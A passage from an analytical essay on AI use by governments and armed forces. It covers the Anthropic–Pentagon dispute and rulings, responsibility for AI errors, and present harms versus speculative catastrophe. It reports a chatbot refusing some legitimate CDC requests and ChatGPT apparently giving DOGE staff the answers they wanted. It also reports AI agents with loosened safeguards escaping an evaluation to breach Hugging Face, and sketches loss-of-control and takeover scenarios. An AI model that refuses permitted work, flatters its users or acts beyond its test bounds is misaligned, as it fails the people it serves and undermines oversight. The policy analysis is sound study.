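| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Tested designs and human judgment | Of the weapon, not of each target |
| EU rule on published text | Disclosure, unless a person has reviewed the text | No |
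| Australian federal policy | Public statements, named officials and assessments | No |
| South African Home Affairs review | Outside review of past documents | Only for past documents |

Judge Wingate's rule about printed copies of cited cases is stricter about individual references than any of the AI rules in the table. Disclosure is useful because readers then know to be careful, but it leaves the checking to them, and they usually have less time and access than the document's writer.

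### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about who may limit a model's use, the firm that built it or the government that bought it. In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the Northern District of California, Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. The strike on the Minab school happened on 28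 February.

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders are legally responsible for an attack and should not need a company's permission for a lawful one. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and a model that refused a request during an operation could lead to deaths.

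The Pentagon also pointed to specific incidents. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations, said Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for any exception to a restriction. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

These examples are weaker than the principle. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the version made for national security work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Before the ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company can't see the military's prompts or switch off a model once the military has installed it.

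Anthropic's best argument is that a builder knows where its product fails. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that the restrictions came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about the Pentagon's military expertise. He also offered to help it move to another supplier. The argument is strong for autonomous weapons, given how inconsistently models behave in simulated crises. It is weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic was partly concerned that the law had not kept up with the technology. In a democracy, it is up to legislators to update the law, though a company can still refuse to sell.

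The two positions are less opposed than the dispute suggests. The Pentagon can insist on its terms and buy from someone else, as Hegseth pointed out at the February meeting. It is harder to say whether the Pentagon could also bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in military work. Two courts have reached different conclusions because the Pentagon relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no basis for believing that Anthropic would. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the government's reasons looked like a pretext. Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo of 2 March, then emailed the company two days later that "we are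 very close here". Lin's permanent injunction still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation rests on a 2018 law about the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found it reasonable to fear a refusal during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

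The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic, since most developers train their models to refuse some requests. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to remove those refusals, even where they reflect a real weakness in the model.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in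 favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. For now, the ban under the 2018 law stands, but the one under the older law does not.

Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have prevented the Minab strike. The limit on surveillance of Americans was irrelevant because the school was in Iran, and the limit on autonomous weapons did not apply because people reviewed and approved the target. A government that wins the right to use a model for any lawful purpose must still verify its targets, and it can no longer claim that the supplier's terms hindered it.

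### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it. The makers and users of a machine that learns can't always predict what it will do. If it causes harm nobody could have foreseen or prevented, it seems unfair to blame anyone, and the machine can't bear blame. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

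The argument from unpredictability is weak for most of the cases in government. An official can predict that a chatbot will sometimes invent a study, even without knowing which one. Dog owners likewise know to keep their dog on a lead, even though they can't say when it will bite. The officials could easily have looked up the references, and doing so was part of their job.

In the case about humanities grants that DOGE had screened with ChatGPT, the government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument in her final ruling of 7 May 2026 and compared it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", according to SDNY Blog's *“The Devil Made Me Do It” Defense Rejected*. She wrote that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the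 criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the answers made sense.

She also suspected that ChatGPT had given DOGE staff the answers they seemed to want. In a passage quoted by the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, she wrote that the model might have inferred from the repeated requests that the staff were looking for reasons to end grants. If so, the staff's own requests helped cause the errors, which makes it even harder to blame the tool.

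Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that McMahon found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and that no law authorised them. DOGE staff had overridden recommendations from the endowment's leaders, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*. Like McMahon's earlier ruling, this one did not depend on ChatGPT's accuracy.

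Even so, the person closest to the tool does not always deserve the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. If an analyst with 12 minutes per target does everything possible in that time and a school still stays on the list, most of the responsibility lies with whoever set the pace and approved the staffing. Likewise, if a minister wants 148 references by Friday, most of the responsibility for errors in them lies with the minister, though the junior official who supplies them could at least say that nobody has checked them.

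Everyone involved should be responsible for what they are able to check. The user of a chatbot should verify its output, and the user's superior should allow enough time for this and ask whether the user did it. The buyer should test the tool and explain its limits to staff, and the builder should disclose known weaknesses. In the West Midlands Police case, for example, the watchdog's investigation covers senior officers as well as the staff member who allegedly used Copilot.

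A narrower gap remains, mostly in evidence and enforcement. If twelve people each relied on the same wrong record, each may have been only slightly careless, and no criminal court could convict any of them of the whole harm. If the prompts and drafts are secret or lost, investigators may not learn who was careless. Secrecy and shared blame are much older than language models, but a model can make both worse by adding a step that leaves no record unless someone keeps the logs.

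Governments could reduce this gap with a simple form. For each factual claim that a decision depends on, someone would enter their name and the outside source they opened to check it. If the claim later proved false, an investigator would know whom to ask, and a blank space would show the superior that nobody had checked.

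## Present harms compared with speculative future risks

Present harms, such as the deaths at Minab or the delay to South Africa's AI policy, have already happened and can be documented. Speculative future risks are possible harms, often very large, whose probability people estimate more from argument and extrapolation than from past cases. The best-known example is an AI system that escapes human control and kills everyone. Researchers and activists disagree sharply about how much attention governments should give to each.

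### Three meanings of "speculative"

People who call a risk speculative may mean that it is improbable, that the argument for it relies on assumptions nobody has confirmed, or only that it hasn't happened yet. These are different claims. The odds of a particular lottery ticket winning are low but well established. Two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war, but that doesn't make one improbable.

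In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually and stay under human control, as earlier technologies did. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They consider nuclear war different because estimates of its probability mostly reflect events that could still go either way. They classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, as a speculative risk like the asteroid.

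The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from researchers who expect much faster progress, rejects this distinction between the risk of nuclear war and the risk of an AI catastrophe. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent, so forecasters don't agree on that probability either. Unknown facts, such as whether a leader already plans an invasion, could also determine whether a nuclear war happens. The researchers conclude that the two risks differ only in degree. This is probably right, but the difference in degree matters because nuclear weapons already exist, while nobody has built an AI system that could kill everyone.

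An incident in July 2026 shows how a risk can stop being speculative in one sense but not in the others. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had stolen internal credentials. Earlier attackers had used AI for single tasks such as writing phishing emails, but a system of AI agents carried out this entire intrusion (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). Hugging Face called it the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting (Hendrix, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. For an evaluation, it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

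The intrusion at Hugging Face is unlikely to have been a stunt, because the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that it reported the intrusion to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists. Willison (2026) linked to a commentary that asked whether the incident was the first known runaway AI agent or very bad marketing.

AI agents have broken into a real company's systems, so this kind of harm is now present. The risk of human extinction from AI is still unproven, and the incident is only weak evidence for it because the damage was limited and OpenAI had deliberately weakened a safeguard. But the incident does count against Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance that a system which takes commands too literally would fail low-stakes tests long before anyone gave it real power, since the models harmed an outside company during a test.

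### The argument for putting present harms first

The argument has four premises:

1. There is good evidence of present harms, while catastrophe is hypothetical.
2. Attention and money are limited.
3. Talk of catastrophe draws both away from present harms.
4. Such talk also flatters the firms that sell AI systems.

One argument holds that governments should deal with present harms before speculative future ones. A well-known version responded to a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks. The letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and cited a paper on the dangers of language models. Four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. They agreed with some of the letter's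 proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including exploited workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products generate.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) applies the argument to armed forces. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and Meredith Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. They object that the debate about foundation models, which include language models, has concentrated on whether someone might use one to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Meanwhile, armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where errors can kill civilians.

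The premise about evidence is true of government use, but more narrowly than it sounds. The invented references are well documented, but their effect on policy mostly isn't, and nobody has established that a language model contributed to the strike on Minab. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Lavender and two other Israeli systems as evidence of civilian deaths, but acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model.

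The critics who want present uses to come first also give warnings, which make up much of their writing on commercial models. An adversary might, for example, extract personal data from a model to choose targets, or plant malicious text in the web pages that developers use for training. In 2024 these critics also warned that commercial models were moving into targeting work, and two years later Claude was part of Maven. A government that acted only on documented harm would have ignored that warning.

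Attention and money are limited, but they don't come from a single pool. There is no evidence that money for the civilian-harm posts Hegseth cut at the Pentagon went to research on human extinction. Present harms and future risks compete more directly for a legislator's time, newspaper space or a grant from a fund for AI research.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's narrative benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Such a warning is useful publicity for their companies because it implies that their products are powerful. That doesn't make it false, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak openly about the risk, also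 signed.

The DAIR statement argues that inflated language about AI leads people to trust its output uncritically and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. Such language could plausibly lead to the kind of overreliance reported among some Maven users, though sales claims and demonstrations seem more likely to cause it than warnings about extinction.

### The case for weighing future risks heavily

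In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price replies to a *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. He argues from ordinary risk management that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An airline might accept a 1 percent chance that a coffee machine fails during a flight, but not a 1 percent chance that a wing does.

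The AI Futures researchers add that proof may come too late. They cite a 3 March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of COVID-19. One group extrapolated from the virus's spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other pointed out that this forecast relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well in other countries. The researchers think that people who treat deep uncertainty about AI as a sign of safety are repeating the second group's mistake.

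Comparing AI to the virus helps their case more than it should, because the virus had already killed people and followed many earlier pandemics, while AI has no comparable record. They anticipate a similar complaint, that they chose a warning that came true over one that didn't, such as the comet scare of 1910. They reply that they only want people to use the best available judgment, which is reasonable but leaves open what that judgment is.

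Preparation can also take decades. The researchers point to antibiotic resistance and climate change, which would be easier to deal with now if earlier generations had started sooner. The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers both present harms and a possible loss of human control. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

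Sceptics dispute the argument that AI will lead to human extinction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) divides this argument into three steps: AI improves itself explosively, this produces a superintelligence, and the superintelligence has goals that prove lethal. All three must hold, so doubt about any one of them lowers the overall probability. That probability can still be high enough to worry about, depending on how doubtful each step is.

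### Two intermediate views

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could do great damage, mostly through people and organisations that use it for their own ends. They list job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than a runaway superintelligence. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage, because nobody can predict which shocks will come. This is compatible with strict rules on present harms. A legal review on Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation and other harms of existing AI.

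Their essay leaves out military AI, so it applies to this subject less than its title suggests. They also wrote in 2025 that they had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. Since then, GenAI.mil and Maven have spread quickly through the US military. The AI Futures researchers had predicted something like this. They argue that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that politicians, officials and armed forces are among the users who matter most.

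They also cite a suspected case from civilian government. In 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs whose calculation, in their view, made no real sense. The calculation matched what four popular AI models recommended when people asked how to set tariffs. The government denies that it used AI and has not said who did the calculation. The match is some evidence of AI use, but the models may have reproduced a simple formula that an official could also have thought of.

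In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) connects present harms to catastrophe. She distinguishes decisive risk, the familiar scenario in which a superintelligence suddenly takes over, from accumulative risk, which builds up from many smaller disruptions. Each disruption weakens the institutions people rely on to recover from the next, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

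She describes this process in four steps. A small fault appears, such as an error in one model's output. It spreads to other systems and people that rely on that output. The effects then amplify one another, and finally the whole system passes a point beyond which it can't recover. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance and unemployment have left societies distrustful and poor. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, governments can't coordinate a response because nobody trusts what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

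The early steps of a collapse scenario have already happened on a small scale. Google's AI summaries repeated invented studies from Australian parliamentary submissions, spreading an error from one system to another, but the result was wasted time and embarrassment, which is far from collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere within months. The pandemic supports her claim about how fast trouble can spread, but most of those economies recovered, which counts against her final claim that recovery becomes impossible. That claim is therefore the weakest part of her argument. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share many of her concerns, think such risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

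Present AI could also contribute to a catastrophe that has another cause. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explores how existing systems might increase known dangers. Nuclear war is the clearest link to military use, because models give erratic advice in simulated crises. If an early-warning centre relied on software as heavily as some Minab planners reportedly did, an error could lead to an attack on an entire country. This could happen without superintelligence, and the habits that would cause it already exist. It is the best reason to doubt that present harms and future risks are separate subjects. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly concludes that research on AI safety should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms.

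### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

The premise that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms is the easiest to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

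Each experiment had four groups of participants. The first read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about AI's immediate risks, the third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

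The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points, though it should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks. The third showed a smaller rise that was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

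One result in the second experiment pointed towards distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. In the third experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points under its conditions. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

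The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes further, saying that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". The experiments can't support that, because participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics complain about years of coverage. The main results also come from separate ratings, so people could give two problems high scores without making the choice between them that a newspaper editor or a minister has to make.

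Talk of extinction may also hold the public's attention less than its critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy or policy organisations, report that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, campaigners on catastrophic risk have a reason to talk about nearer harms too.

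### Evidence on money and laws

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinion, so they did not test whether talk of catastrophe affects budgets and legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as the open questions. These matter more to the critics' argument than survey participants' opinions do.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines step by step the claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms, and finds it largely unsupported. It relies partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring current harms as concern about extinction grew. This evidence is useful but limited, because attention to every aspect of AI increased after ChatGPT's release, and attention to present harms might have grown even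 faster if it had not had to compete with concern about extinction.

Counts of bills also don't show how lawmakers divided their time between present harms and speculative future risks. Narayanan and Kapoor report that US state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them, which shows only that lawmakers were willing to spend time on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe how the fight over California's AI safety bill that year brought opponents of such regulation together. Both sides surely put effort into this fight that some of them could have spent on present harms, but the amount is unknown.

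The best evidence that speculative risks distract from present harms in lawmaking comes from Khlaaf and colleagues. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models that mainly used biological sequence data. Those thresholds reflected fears about future weapons. Almost no model exceeded them, so the rule effectively exempted existing military uses, which already posed a danger.

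The fear of future weapons probably did not cause the omission, though. The European Union's AI Act covers many present harms and still exempts military systems, so legislators can have other reasons for leaving out armed forces. Governments rarely want outside rules for their own militaries. Without the concern about biological weapons, the order might have contained no threshold, and it still would not have covered the targeting software.

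Evidence on funding is weaker still. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI safety research concentrates on what models can do and neglects how people actually misuse them, but they give no budget figures. To test the premise about money, researchers would need to classify the grants of several large funders before and after the spring of 2023, when the open letter and the extinction statement appeared, and check whether funding for work on present harms grew more slowly than funding in comparable fields. Until someone does this, the premise is unproven, though it may still be true of a particular foundation or ministry.

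### A comparison of expected deaths

People who give future risks great weight often multiply the number of possible deaths by the probability that they happen. This gives the expected number of deaths, which is the average over many repetitions. For example, a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people gives 10 expected deaths a year.

The UN mission counted at least 156 deaths at Minab. Suppose a disaster of this size happened every year. To find the yearly chance of an event killing all 8 billion people that gives the same expected toll, divide one number by the other:

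156 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000002

That is about 1 in 51 million. The table shows the result for other probabilities, each spread evenly over a century.

| Chance over a century | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1 in 2,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| About 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 51 million | 156 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

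The 5 percent comes from a survey of machine-learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite. The median respondent gave that probability to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence. The survey did not specify a period of a century, so the yearly figure is only an illustration. The second row uses a 10 percent chance for each of the three links in El Louadi's chain, given that the earlier ones hold. The last row uses a much more sceptical 1 percent for each link, and the resulting toll is still about half that of an event like Minab every year.

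The figure of 156 is equally artificial. The strike happened once, and nobody has shown how much of it to attribute to a language model. If the model's share were a tenth, the matching yearly chance would fall to about 1 in 500 million. But the comparison also omits all other deaths involving AI and all harms short of death, such as lost grants or a ruined reputation. If the true yearly toll were a hundred times larger, the matching chance would be about 1 in 500,000.

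By this arithmetic, a person can dismiss the future risk on numbers alone only if they are confident that the yearly chance of extinction is well below 1 in 51 million. It is hard to see what evidence could justify such confidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the method because nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules and the cards. For AI catastrophe, there is no record of similar events and no precise model. The estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude, and the table shows how such differences change the answer.

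This is a good reason not to set a budget by the table. It doesn't show that the probability is zero, though, and a government that spends nothing on the risk acts as if it were. But under the table's method, with 8 billion lives at stake, almost any invented danger outweighs a real school unless someone can show that its probability is extremely small. Officials therefore can't use the calculation to decide which of a hundred imagined catastrophes deserves money. They have to examine the arguments for each one, which were already in dispute.

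Another weakness is that the sum compares the sizes of problems but ignores whether anyone can solve them. Suppose a million dollars spent on better target databases would prevent a tenth of 156 yearly deaths, or about 16. To prevent as many expected deaths, the same money spent on AI control research would have to lower the yearly chance of extinction by about 2 in a billion. That is 0.2 percent of the risk if the yearly chance is 1 in a million, but a tenth of it if the chance is 1 in 51 million.

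Nobody knows whether such research can achieve either reduction, and some well-meant policies could increase the risk. The benefit of fixing the databases is easier to judge, because officials have described what went wrong at Minab. This favours spending on the present harm, but only for the first few million dollars, because more money will prevent fewer deaths once the databases are in order.

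Claims of justice don't fit into a sum of harms. The parents of a child killed at Minab can demand an investigation and compensation from the government that fired the missiles. Their claim comes from what was done to them, and it would be no weaker if the same money could lower the risk of extinction. The DAIR statement calls for the people whom AI systems already affect, such as migrants facing digital border controls and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output, to have a say in what governments regulate.

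A government still has duties to the people it has already harmed, even though future people have interests too and a catastrophe would also be an injustice to its victims. It should verify targets and correct false public records before it weighs probabilities, much as a company has to pay its debts before it decides what to invest. It then has a real choice about how to use its remaining resources, and rough judgments of probability and tractability are better than none.

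### Measures that serve both concerns

Many measures would be useful whichever side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor list "no regret" policies that would help no matter what AI turns out to be, including mandatory reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, transparency from developers and more technical expertise in government. For military systems, Khlaaf and colleagues want traceability, meaning a record of the data and work behind each model.

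Logs would help address both present harms and speculative future risks. They would help investigators trace a model's part in a strike such as the one on Minab, and help a developer notice that its agents had left a test environment. Independent checks, and enough time to make them, would also help with both, since a commander who can't catch an outdated database entry is unlikely to catch a model that deliberately misleads.

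Other measures require a choice between reducing present harms and reducing speculative risks. People who fear a superintelligence often want nonproliferation, which means limiting who has the most capable models through licences, export controls or a ban on releasing them openly. A few companies are easier to monitor than thousands. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this concentrates power, weakens competition and makes many users depend on the same flawed model. They prefer to make capable AI widely available, though they admit this would make a superintelligence harder to contain if one appeared.

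Kasirzadeh proposes combining the two approaches. Separate bodies would monitor harms building up in particular sectors, while a central authority would oversee the most advanced AI development. Nearly everyone would probably accept the sector bodies. But the central authority would need some of the powers that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, so her plan only partly resolves the disagreement.

Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that military systems may need to be entirely separate from commercial models. Separation would block some ways of attacking those systems and keep personal data out of them. But a model built only for the armed forces would be harder for outsiders to test, and the researchers accept that separation would not fix the models' underlying inaccuracy. It would reduce some present dangers but create another, and its effect on later ones is uncertain.

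The Hugging Face intrusion is an example of such a choice. When the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved malware. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company then turned to a Chinese model. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration had required US companies to limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that such limits could leave defenders without tools while attackers found others.

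The same incident also supports the limits, because the models that carried out the attack had weakened safeguards. Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations have since formed an alliance to develop open security tools. Platformer sees the alliance mainly as a lobbying effort, while regulators are considering restrictions on open models. A narrower solution would be to give full capabilities to defenders whose identity a company has verified. That would reduce the conflict, but someone would still have to decide who counts as a defender, and a defender's account could be stolen.
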